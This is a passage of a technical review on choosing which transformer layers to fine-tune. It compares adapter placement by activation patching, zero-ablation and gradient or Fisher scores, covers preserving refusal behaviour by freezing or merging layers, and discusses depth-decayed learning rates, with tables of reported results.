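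The more informative test was to train adapters on separate groups of layers, with three random seeds for each group. The table gives the change in accuracy on noisy maths problems, in percentage points, relative to no adapter. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
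| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Patching failed to find good layers for adapters, but it didn't reliably pick the worst ones either, so the table only partly supports Labiosa and colleagues' conclusion that the layers their diagnostics flag are the worst places for adapters. On Phi-3.5, patching recovery was highest in layers 1 to 8, where adapters lost only about a point, while adapters in layers 10 to 14 did the most damage. On Llama-3, patching recovery was also higher in early layers, and layers 5 to 9 were the worst group in the table. But when the researchers trained new adapters, including some in Llama-3's layers 10 to 14, those lost 12.2 points. Gradient norm and a weight measure, not patching, flagged Qwen's layers 8 to 11.

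They attribute the damage to "cascade disruption". Patching inserts the exact clean state for one input, while an adapter applies a learned change to every input, including clean ones that the model already handled well. Every later layer then receives inputs that differ from those it saw in pretraining. To check this, they compared hidden states with and without the adapter on clean problems. The states were identical before the adapted layers, started to differ there, and stayed different through the output. The total difference was largest for adapters in the earliest layers.

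This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the results. An early adapter has more layers after it, so its total would tend to be larger even if the difference at each layer were the same. If this total determined the damage, layers 0 to 4 would be the worst place to train, but they weren't. Larger disruption correlated with lower accuracy on all four models tested (rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.66), but with six groups of layers per model, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

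There was also very little to gain in this experiment. The best adapter added 1.1 points, and training all layers lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points. A group of layers could therefore look good because training it changed the answers less. This makes the sweep better evidence of where training does the least harm than of where it helps most.

In an earlier evaluation by the same researchers, an adapter on layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained with an extra penalty for changing the hidden states, seemed to add 7.3 points. But the evaluation stopped every answer after 100 tokens, often before the model had finished its working, and scored these unfinished answers as empty. Adapters that produced shorter answers scored higher because more of their answers finished within the limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lost 3.5 points. Raising the limit also turned a Qwen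 adapter's gain of 11.6 points into a loss of 7.5.

### Patching from a tuned model

The two-weight example suggests a better score. With a fully trained copy of the model, one could move its activations into the original and see which ones bring the improvement. Moving the trained copy's $b x_2$ term would remove the whole error, so the score would correctly pick out $b$. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) applied this idea to the 24-layer Pythia-410M and then trained adapters on the selected layers.

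Asiaee first fine-tuned all the weights on three tasks: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). Asiaee measured improvement by the log-probability of the reference answer. The model has 408 attention heads and MLPs, and patching five of them recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU and all of it on PubMedQA. The improvement on GSM8K was spread across more components, with five recovering 34% of it and sixteen recovering 69%.

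For the training test, Asiaee compared LoRA on the selected layers with LoRA on random layers and on all layers. The number of trainable weights was exactly the same in each comparison, so adapters on all layers had a lower rank. The test covered nine combinations of rank and number of layers, with three seeds each. On GSM8K, the average loss was 1.310 for the layers chosen by patching, 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for all layers. Patching also did worse than the two other selection methods tested. On MMLU and PubMedQA, patching had a slightly lower loss than random selection in all three seeds, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

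This test is limited because Asiaee chose layers using only the scores of attention heads, although MLPs filled three to five of the top five places. Choosing layers by their MLP scores might work better. The model was also too weak to answer most questions, and on MMLU 89% of the improvement came from learning to stop after the answer. Even though the score came from a model that had already learned the task, it gave no clear advantage over picking layers at random.

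Asiaee's theory shows how this can happen. Let $R$ be the expected loss on the task, and suppose that the loss changes by at most $C$ times any change in the model's outputs. For some adapter on the chosen layers,

$$R_{\text{adapter}} \le R_{\text{tuned}} + C\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}})$$

The first gap, $\delta_{\text{patch}}$, is the distance between the outputs of the patched model and those of the fully tuned one. The second, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the distance between the outputs of the adapter and those of the patched model. Good patching results suggest that the first gap is small, but they don't measure the second, because a patch inserts the right activations directly while an adapter has to compute them from its inputs. Since the bound is only an upper limit on the loss, an adapter on layers with poor patching results could still train well.

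The same distinction may explain why patching works better as a guide to steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its weights. One form of steering adds a *function vector* to a hidden state to make the model perform a task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the layers where this worked best overlapped substantially with the peaks in patching recovery, for example layers 14 to 22 in Mistral. This overlap is expected, since steering and patching are almost the same operation.

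### Choosing layers by zero-ablation

The main evidence for causal scores comes from *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, by Zuo, Huang and Wang. Their Adaptive-LoRA method scores layers by zero-ablation on the base model before fine-tuning, puts adapters on the highest-scoring layers and freezes the rest. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters on 8 of the 28 layers averaged 59.1% on eight commonsense tasks, compared with 56.9% for adapters of the same rank on every layer. On three maths tasks, the 8-layer setup averaged 43.3% and the all-layer setup 41.1%.

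These results come from one seed. In later runs with three seeds on other models, the average gain ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points and was smallest on the two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights. So the advantage over all-layer LoRA seems real for smaller models, but the choice of layers may not have caused it, since training any eight layers might have helped.

Zuo and colleagues also found that the important layers vary by task. They chose the top 7 of 24 layers in a smaller model for each of four instruction datasets, and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of layers in both divided by the number in either. The average was 39.5%, compared with roughly 17% for random sets of seven. The Chinese and English versions of one dataset overlapped by 75%, but three of the six pairs overlapped by only 27.3%, which means they shared three layers. These must have been layers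 0 to 2, because every set included them. The score therefore reflects both a general tendency to rank the first few layers highly and differences that depend on the data.

Accuracy barely depended on the number of prompts used to compute the scores. It was 59.4% with 10 prompts, 59.6% with 20, 59.8% with 30, 59.9% with 50 and 59.7% with 100. Scoring took 14 seconds with 10 prompts and 137 seconds with 100. The main result, which used 250 prompts, was lower at 59.1%, so differences of half a point are probably noise. Small samples often select partly different layers, so the similar accuracies also suggest that several sets of eight layers work about equally well.

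The decisive test is whether choosing layers by zero-ablation works better than choosing the same number of layers in other ways. Zuo and colleagues ran this test on a 36-layer model with Chinese instructions. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), where lower is better.

| Layers trained | Zero-ablation | First layers | Last layers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
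| 4 | 21.05 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 |
| 8 | 17.11 | 17.32 | 19.79 | 19.48 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 |
| 16 | 10.31 | 11.71 | 12.03 | 11.85 |
| 20 | 9.04 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.84 |
| 24 | 7.91 | 7.92 | 9.07 | 8.36 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 |
| 32 | 6.32 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.30 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Zero-ablation beats random selection at every size up to 28 layers, by as much as 25% at 12 layers. But training the first layers, which requires no scores, does about as well as zero-ablation at 4, 8 and 24 layers and better at 28 and 32. Zero-ablation is clearly better only from 12 to 20 layers. It also tends to rank early layers highly, so part of its lead over random selection may come from depth rather than anything specific to the task.

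The size of the advantage also varies between experiments. On a 24-layer model, with two seeds, training the eight layers chosen by zero-ablation gave a perplexity only 2% to 4% lower than training the last eight. In the table, the gap is 18% when 12 of 36 layers are trained.

Perplexity fell as more layers were trained, from 12.32 with 12 layers to 5.75 with all 36, whereas in the main experiment training fewer layers gave higher accuracy. The datasets and models differ, but better fit can hardly explain why training 8 layers beat training all 28. Restricting training may instead have prevented some other damage.

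The paper has only one accuracy figure for random selection, 70.2%, compared with 75.2% for layers chosen with prompts from the training data. The entry for random selection doesn't specify the training dataset, so the two results may not be directly comparable. A cleaner comparison used the same English training data in both cases, and scores from coding prompts gave 73.5%, 1.7 points less than scores from matching prompts. These results are moderate evidence that zero-ablation is better than choosing at random and weak evidence that it is better than a sensible rule based on depth.

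### Why the results differ

The two papers disagree partly because they use different baselines. Zuo and colleagues compare their layers with training every layer, while Labiosa and colleagues compare theirs with no training. On Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, training even the worst group of layers in the repair experiment beat training all layers, by 3.3 and 5.8 points respectively. Both papers therefore find that training a few layers can be better than training all of them. Most of Adaptive-LoRA's gain could come from training fewer layers, and a smaller part from which layers it chooses.

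How much the model has left to learn probably matters too. The models in the repair experiment already solved 78% to 89% of the clean problems, so training could lower their accuracy more than raise it. The damage on Phi-3.5 grew from 2.8 to 7.8 points as the middle group widened from three layers to seven. In the commonsense experiment, all-layer LoRA improved from 48.5% to 60.4% as the adapter rank rose from 4 to 32, and every method in Asiaee's comparison on GSM8K also did best with the largest adapters. Adding capacity may matter more than placing it well when adapters are too small for the task, but it can do harm when the model already performs well.

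This could also explain why early layers look good in one paper and late layers in the other. A change in an early layer affects every later layer, so it is a powerful way to fit new text with few trained layers. The first layers did beat the last at every size in the perplexity table. But such a change can also disrupt the model's existing abilities in more ways. Testing this explanation would require measuring both the fit to new data and the loss of old abilities on the same adapters.

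Some of the layers that did badly in the repair experiment may only have had the wrong learning rate, because each model used one rate for all groups of layers. At a rate of 0.00005, every group in Mistral lost between 4.3 and 19.4 points. A single adapter retrained at 0.00001 gained 0.13 points, so the researchers excluded Mistral from their conclusions. A layer-wise learning rate scheme needs to distinguish layers that might only need a lower rate from layers that training doesn't help.

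Answer length also matters. When Labiosa and colleagues repeated their experiment on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, the effects nearly vanished. The one clear loss was 1.8 points, in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5. They suggest that damage builds up in a long solution because each small error affects the steps after it. Adaptive-LoRA also beat all-layer LoRA on maths problems with written working, so long answers don't always reverse the result. A test with only short answers could miss most of the damage from training the wrong layers, and a test with long answers can give a damaged model a higher score if it cuts the answers off too early.

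## Deciding whether to train important layers harder or protect them

A layer can matter for the task the model is about to learn, which can justify training it harder, or for abilities the model should keep, which can justify protecting it. Many layers matter for both, and a single importance score can't separate the two.

The two kinds of importance also need different measurements. Suppose training moves the weights of layer $l$ by a small step $\delta_l$ while the other layers stay fixed. If the model already performs its old tasks well, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so the losses change by roughly

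$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} \approx g_l^\top \delta_l, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_l^\top H_l\, \delta_l$$

Here $g_l$ is the gradient of the new-task loss. $H_l$ holds the second derivatives of the old loss, or its curvature, which determines how fast that loss rises as the weights move from their current values. The gradient norm on new-task data therefore estimates how much a layer can help with the new task. For the old abilities, the average gradient can be tiny even in essential layers, so the empirical Fisher score, which roughly estimates curvature, is a better choice.

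### The four cases

Each layer can score high or low on each kind of importance, which gives four cases:

| Importance for the new task | Importance for existing abilities | Suggested action | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Train at the base rate or faster | The retention data may miss an ability that the layer supports |
| High | High | Train with smaller steps or a penalty, and test old abilities often | Long steps cause forgetting, and short ones slow learning |
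| Low | High | Freeze | Training earlier layers still changes this layer's inputs |
| Low | Low | Freeze to save memory, or train at the base rate | The layer may become useful later in training |

Training a layer harder conflicts with protecting it only when both scores are high. Smaller steps are a reasonable compromise in that case, because the gain shrinks in proportion to the step size while the damage shrinks with its square.

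A single score can't show which layers are in conflict. In the repair experiment, the Qwen2.5-7B layers flagged by gradient norm were the worst group to train, perhaps because they mattered for both the new task and the old abilities. A second score might have revealed this conflict before training.

### Protecting layers with high causal scores

L2-LoRA uses causal scores to protect layers. When Zhang and colleagues traced Llama2-7B on commonsense and maths problems, the indirect effects were largest in the lower layers. In versions of the model fine-tuned for maths or code, the effects had moved to higher layers. They concluded that the lower layers store general knowledge and that fine-tuning puts new skills higher up. Their method adds a penalty to the task loss:

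$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \kappa \sum_l s_l\, \|\Delta W_l\|_2^2$$

Here $\Delta W_l$ is the LoRA correction to layer $l$, $s_l$ is the layer's normalised indirect effect on general data, and $\kappa$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A layer with twice the score receives twice the penalty for the same change. Like weight decay under LoRA, the penalty pulls each layer back towards its pretrained weights.

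To avoid the cost of tracing, however, Zhang and colleagues replaced the measured scores with a fixed curve. The weight of the penalty is 1 in the lowest third of the layers and a small constant $\tau$ in the highest third. In the middle third of an $L$-layer model it is

$$s_l = \tau + (1-\tau)\left(1 - \frac{l - L/3}{L/3}\right)^3$$

Halfway through the network, the penalty has fallen seven-eighths of the way to $\tau$. The main results therefore test a depth-based rule inspired by causal tracing, not the causal scores themselves. The paper doesn't compare this curve with the measured scores or with an equal penalty on every layer, so it can't show how much the choice of layers contributed.

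The headline result on retention is also weak. Llama-7B averaged 29.8% on MMLU before training. After fine-tuning on 170,000 commonsense examples, it averaged 23.1% with LoRA and 28.3% with L2-LoRA. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and all three results are close to that. The LoRA figure also comes from another paper. A second table by Zhang and colleagues gives 25.7% for LoRA after the same stage of training, which halves the gap to 2.6 points. After further training on maths and then on general instructions, both methods scored below 24%. (One set of four subject scores appears twice in that table, for different methods and with different averages, so at least one row is probably wrong.)

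L2-LoRA also did better than LoRA on the new tasks. For example, it scored 65.3% on GSM8K with Llama2-7B, compared with 60.6% for LoRA. If limiting weight changes improves the target task, ordinary LoRA may have changed the weights too much, and a lower learning rate for every layer might also have helped.

Two smaller experiments are better evidence for protecting the lower layers. In one, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of Llama2-7B at a time on maths problems. Higher layers gained more on maths and lost less on three general benchmarks, although the differences were only a point or two. In the other, they trained a few layers from the bottom or the top of a 32-layer model and tested it on MMLU and AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems:

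| Layers trained | MMLU (%) | AddSub (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest 2 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Highest 4 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| Highest 6 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Here MMLU starts well above the guessing level, so the losses are more meaningful. Training the lowest two layers lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points without any measurable learning, while training the highest two added 10 points on AddSub with almost no loss on MMLU. But the untrained model's 3% score on simple sums suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. The last layers are a natural place to fix that, so they might have less of an advantage on a task that requires new knowledge.

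### Freezing safety layers

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its ability to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) identified a group of adjacent middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones (layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct). Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved refusals much better than training the whole model, with similar performance on the new task.

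Full fine-tuning is an easy baseline to beat, because freezing any group of layers limits how much the model can change. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that freezing layers can help when a few harmful examples enter the data by accident, but doesn't stop deliberate retraining. They also found that freezing the published safety layers worked no better against deliberate retraining than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model.

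Ordinary fine-tuning may also leave the ability to recognise harmful requests intact. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models. They applied the same probes to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data, 84 of which had become noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version. But at the last token before the answer, the separation between the two kinds of request fell to a median of 38% of its original size in those 84 versions, compared with 87% in the others.

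The two groups of models began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, though this doesn't show which weights caused the change, because hidden states accumulate over depth. The result suggests that a score based on recognising harmful requests could protect an ability that was never at risk. A retention score should measure the behaviour itself, in this case refusal.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to this by computing Fisher information separately on refusals and science questions. For each weight matrix, they measured the curvature in its steepest direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this curvature in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals fell.

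They conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the final step from recognising a request to refusing it. Patching activations also pointed to the final layer, but the method produces that result almost automatically, as causal tracing does. Higher curvature after training doesn't show that freezing the last layer would have prevented the damage. These papers don't establish a fixed choice of layers that is safe to carry over from one model to another.

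Freezing individual weights has similar limits. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) froze the weights most relevant to safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on an ordinary task. With nothing frozen, 53.8% of harmful requests succeeded, many of which were disguised. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights reduced the success rate to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%.

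They argue that safety depends on combinations of weights, so training can overwrite it by changing the weights that aren't frozen. Their method first rewrites each matrix in new coordinates, based on the activations that safety examples produce, and then freezes the most sensitive 10%. This reduced the success rate to 14.7%. The change of coordinates mattered less on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where freezing weights in the original coordinates reduced the rate from 20.8% to 9.2%, and the full method reduced it to 6.9% with slightly lower maths accuracy.

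Layers can also be protected after training. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model first, then merges only the layers that have moved away from safe behaviour with their counterparts in a safety-aligned model. This reduced harmful outputs in four models with little loss of performance on the new task. It also avoids the need to predict which layers will be damaged, which seems difficult given the experiments above.

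The choice of data can matter more than the choice of layers. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Fine-tuning on maths and medical questions mostly didn't, except for maths in one model. So it makes sense to check whether ordinary fine-tuning damages an ability before restricting training to protect it.

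### Training layers with a strong task signal

The argument for training important layers harder is that changing a layer with a weak task signal can help the task little but might still damage an old ability. Training only the layers with a strong signal could therefore improve both learning and retention.

Pang and colleagues tested this by placing LoRA adapters only in layers whose input-output cosine similarity averaged below 0.85. These layers tend to have high Fisher scores on the new task. They fine-tuned four models on maths and measured retention with three commonsense benchmarks. They also trained adapters on the same number of randomly chosen layers. The table gives average maths accuracy, then average commonsense accuracy, in percent.

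| Model | Before training | LoRA on all layers | Random layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

Selecting layers gave the best average on both measures for every model. Compared with all-layer LoRA, it improved maths accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.1 points, but commonsense accuracy by 6.0 to 14.3 points. The main benefit was therefore less forgetting, even though the method never measured which layers the old abilities depended on.

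The share of the improvement in retention that comes from choosing the right layers varies a lot between models. Choosing layers at random gave 90% of the improvement on Llama-3.2-3B, where training fewer layers was nearly enough, but only 16% on Mistral-7B. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, and a different random choice of layers could change these percentages considerably.

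The retention scores of the other two models are harder to interpret. Guessing would give about 28% on the commonsense benchmarks, and both models started only a little above that. Llama-3-8B then rose from 32.0% to 61.7% after all-layer LoRA on code. Training on code is unlikely to teach much common sense, so the low starting score probably reflects a problem with the answer format. The results for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are more informative. Mistral-7B lost 18 points even when only selected layers were trained.

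Selection also had better averages than LoRA on every model when the new task was code, though the gains on the code benchmark were again small. When the new task was maths, selection retained more than did two methods that trained every layer with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On Llama-3.2-3B, those methods kept 52.5% and 50.9% on the commonsense benchmarks, compared with 58.1% for selection. This is fair evidence that a task score can help retention as well as learning, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a layer is safe to change.

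Other results favour training some layers more than others. *GEM* (2025) gives more trainable weights to layers where gradients are large relative to the weights and concentrated in a few weights. This worked better than giving every layer the same number or using either criterion alone. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B to respond more safely, using directions that a separate network had linked to safety. Training four layers gave 96.8% safe responses, compared with 92.4% for all 26. The four included layers 5 and 10, described in the paper as too shallow to work well alone, so the result is better evidence for training fewer layers than for avoiding early ones.

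### Conflicting advice about the lower layers

Pang and colleagues' method probably trains many of the layers that L2-LoRA protects, since its Fisher scores were highest in the early layers. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contradicts L2-LoRA more directly. It covers continued pretraining, in which a model keeps learning from raw text instead of from questions and answers.

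Wu and colleagues used two scores. One measures how much each layer changes the probability of the model's final prediction. For the other, they hid the examples in a prompt from a given layer onwards and measured how abruptly the effect on the output changed from one layer to the next. Deep layers scored high on the first and shallow layers on the second. They therefore trained the shallow half and froze the deep half, to preserve the layers which they see as carrying out tasks.

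Both Zhang et al. and Wu et al. found that disrupting information in the lower layers has a strong effect. Zhang et al. took this as a sign that the layers store knowledge that needs protection, while Wu et al. took it as a sign that the layers can adapt. Only a training experiment can settle whether to protect these layers or train them harder.

Wu and colleagues ran one on Qwen3-0.6B, training on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. The table gives average accuracy on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese multiple-choice exams, when the model writes its answer.

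| Layers trained | C-Eval (%) | CMMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.62 | 25.11 |
| Deep half | 25.39 | 25.17 |
| Shallow half | 29.40 | 28.25 |

Training the shallow half gave the best results on both exams, and scoring the answers by probability gave the same winner. But random guessing would score 25%, and the paper doesn't report the original model's scores. All three versions may have lost much of what that model learned from its 36 trillion training tokens. The paper's examples of good output from the winning version include one that wrongly calls New York "the capital of the United States". The reported standard deviation of zero comes from evaluating the same trained model five times, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

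The learning rate may also explain part of the gap. Training only the shallow half reached a lower final loss than training everything, although full training could have made the same changes and left the deep half unchanged. This suggests that the shared learning rate of 0.00003, or another setting, didn't suit the full run.

The two papers also train their models for different purposes. L2-LoRA makes limited changes to teach a task through worked examples. Much of this may involve learning how to answer, which the last layers can do without disturbing earlier computation. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of raw text could require broader changes to how the model represents language, which would have to start in earlier layers. Wu and colleagues' exams also measure a mix of learning and retention, because Qwen3 had probably seen similar material in pretraining.

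For fine-tuning on a narrow task, the test that trained a few layers from either end is better evidence than the continued pretraining result, because its model scored well above chance before training and old and new abilities were measured separately. But it covers only one model and one task. An experiment could explain the disagreement by trying both allocations on both kinds of data, tuning the learning rate for each, and testing the original model too.

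### A procedure with two scores

No single rule about early or late layers fits all these results. It is safer to score the new task and the existing abilities separately:

1. Choose one test for what the model should learn and others for what it should keep. Run the original model on all of them, and replace any retention test where it scores close to guessing.
2. Fine-tune briefly with the same settings for every layer. If the old abilities survive, there may be no need to protect any layers.
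3. Compute a task score for each layer from new-task examples. The mean gradient norm per weight is a reasonable default.
4. Compute a retention score from examples of the abilities to keep, using the empirical Fisher score per weight. For refusals, the examples should pair harmful requests with refusals, not just test whether the model recognises the requests.
5. Compare the two rankings. If they are nearly the same, the scores may reflect a general pattern over depth and can't separate the two aims. A lower learning rate for all layers is then a simpler option.
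6. Otherwise, assign each layer to one of the four cases. Where both scores are high, start with small steps.
7. Repeat the retention tests and scores during training.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares how far fine-tuning shifts each layer's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. This comparison can make step 4 more specific by helping distinguish layers where training disrupts safety from layers that simply adapt to a new format. It requires a trial run, which step 2 already provides.

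Step 7 matters because scores measured before training can go out of date. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates which at first avoid the directions important for safety can later turn towards them. The first check should come early because, in the runs where Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals, most of the loss of separation before the answer had occurred by step 25 of 200.

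None of these papers tests the full procedure, so its results need comparing with simpler schemes. The six-layer example shows how it differs from using one score. Suppose the original scores now measure importance for an ability to keep, and gradients on a new task give a second set:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
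| Task score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Action | Optional | Optional | Freeze | Small steps | Train | Optional |

The cutoff is the equal share, 0.167. Layers 3 and 4 would look alike if we used only the retention scores, and freezing both would block one of the two best places to learn the new task. The task scores alone wouldn't separate layer 4 from layer 5, and training both at the full rate would risk harming the old ability. Layer 5's retention score is just below the cutoff, so recomputing it on new examples is worthwhile before raising that layer's learning rate.

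## Learning rates that fall with depth, without any scores

Depth decay sets each layer's learning rate by its position in the network, without first measuring anything about the layer as the earlier schemes do. The layer nearest the output trains at the full rate, and each layer below it trains at a fixed fraction of the rate of the layer above. Papers also call this discriminative fine-tuning or layer-wise learning-rate decay. It takes no extra computation and adds only one number to tune, so a score-based scheme is worth using only if it performs better.

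### The ULMFiT rule

*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) introduced the method as part of ULMFiT, a recipe for turning a pretrained language model into a text classifier. The model was a three-layer LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and that transformers have largely replaced. Howard and Ruder chose the top layer's learning rate by training that layer alone, then divided that rate by 2.6 for each layer below. They gave no derivation for 2.6 but found that it worked well in their experiments.

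With $L$ layers and a factor of $d$ per layer, the multipliers and their mean are

$$m_l = d^{\,L-l}, \qquad \bar m = \frac{1 - d^L}{L(1-d)}$$

ULMFiT's rule is $d = 1/2.6 \approx 0.385$. The table applies it to the six-layer example, next to the traced scores from earlier.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Multiplier | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.148 | 0.385 | 1 |
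| Multiplier rescaled to a mean of 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 1.42 | 3.70 |

The multipliers in the second row average 0.27, so adding depth decay without changing the base rate also cuts the average learning rate by 73%. Either change could explain a difference in results. The third row keeps the average at the base rate, but the top layer's learning rate is then 3.7 times as high as before, which may make training unstable.

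Howard and Ruder tested the parts of their recipe on film reviews (IMDb), question types (TREC-6) and news topics (AG). Besides depth decay, the recipe includes gradual unfreezing, which trains the top layer first and adds the others one by one, and a schedule in which the learning rate rises quickly and then falls slowly. The table gives validation error in percent.

| Method | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
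|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Depth decay | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing and schedule | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Depth decay alone lowered the error on every dataset. But the uniform run used a rate of 0.001 for every layer, while depth decay started from 0.01 at the top. The next two layers down had rates of about 0.0038 and 0.0015, so the top three layers all had higher rates than in the uniform run. Some of the gain may come from a better learning rate rather than from the decay.

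Adding depth decay to the other two techniques made very little difference. The validation sets were a tenth of the training data, so the last two rows differ by about one review out of 2,500 on IMDb, two questions out of 550 on TREC-6, and four articles out of 12,000 on AG, where decay did slightly worse.

### General features and gradual unfreezing

The argument for smaller steps in the lower layers comes from computer vision. The first layers of an image network detect general features such as edges and textures, while the last layers detect features specific to the task it was trained on. A new task can reuse the general features, so large steps in the lower layers risk erasing them for little gain. Howard and Ruder assumed that language models work similarly.

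Some evidence suggests that the top layers need the most change. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) studied fine-tuning on small datasets with BERT, an early transformer that researchers mostly fine-tuned to classify text. Resetting BERT's top layers to random values before fine-tuning made learning faster and improved the results. This suggests that those layers were too specialised to the pretraining task to be a good starting point, though it doesn't show that the lower layers need protection.

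Gradual unfreezing applies the same reasoning in steps. Only the last layer trains during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The next layer down joins in the second epoch, and so on until every layer is training. This delays the lower layers more than it slows them down. In the six-layer example, layer 1 would start in epoch 6 and still train for 45 of the 50 epochs that Howard and Ruder suggest for training a classifier.

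A delay could help because the new classifier on top starts from random weights, so its first gradients are a poor indication of how the layers below should change. This reason is weaker for a language model that learns to write answers, since it keeps its pretrained output layer. Depth decay may still help there. When Howard and Ruder applied it while ULMFiT's language model was training on the task's text, before the classifier was added, the final error fell by 0.14 to 0.31 points.

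### Milder factors for deeper networks

A factor that suits three layers is far too steep for 24, because it compounds with each layer. Under ULMFiT's rule, the lowest of 24 layers would train at about three ten-billionths of the top layer's rate. With a factor of 0.65, the lowest layer would train at $0.65^{23}$, or about 0.00005, of the top rate, and only the top six layers would train at more than a tenth of it. A factor of 0.9 would give the lowest layer 0.089 of the top rate and keep 22 of the 24 layers above a tenth.

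It is easier to choose the fraction $b$ of the top rate that the lowest layer should have, then calculate the factor:

$$d = b^{1/(L-1)}$$

For $b = 0.1$, this gives 0.63 for 6 layers, 0.81 for 12, 0.90 for 24, 0.93 for 32 and 0.97 for 80.

*ELECTRA* (2020), which introduced a model similar to BERT, uses settings very close to these, with a factor of 0.8 for 12 layers and 0.9 for 24. Both factors give the lowest layer almost the same share of the top rate. For the 12-layer Base model, the search covered factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 but not 1, so it didn't test whether decay was better than a uniform rate. A replication, *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021), notes that a bug made the original code use a lower decay value than the stated one, so the published scores may not reflect a factor of 0.8.

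Vision transformers, which process image patches much as language models process tokens, often use steeper decay. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (Graemer and Di Caprio, 2026) gives 0.70 as the original fine-tuning setting for EVA-02. *OlmoEarth v1.2* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.65 for models of satellite images.

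| Model | Layers | Factor | Lowest layer's rate (top layer = 1) | Mean multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
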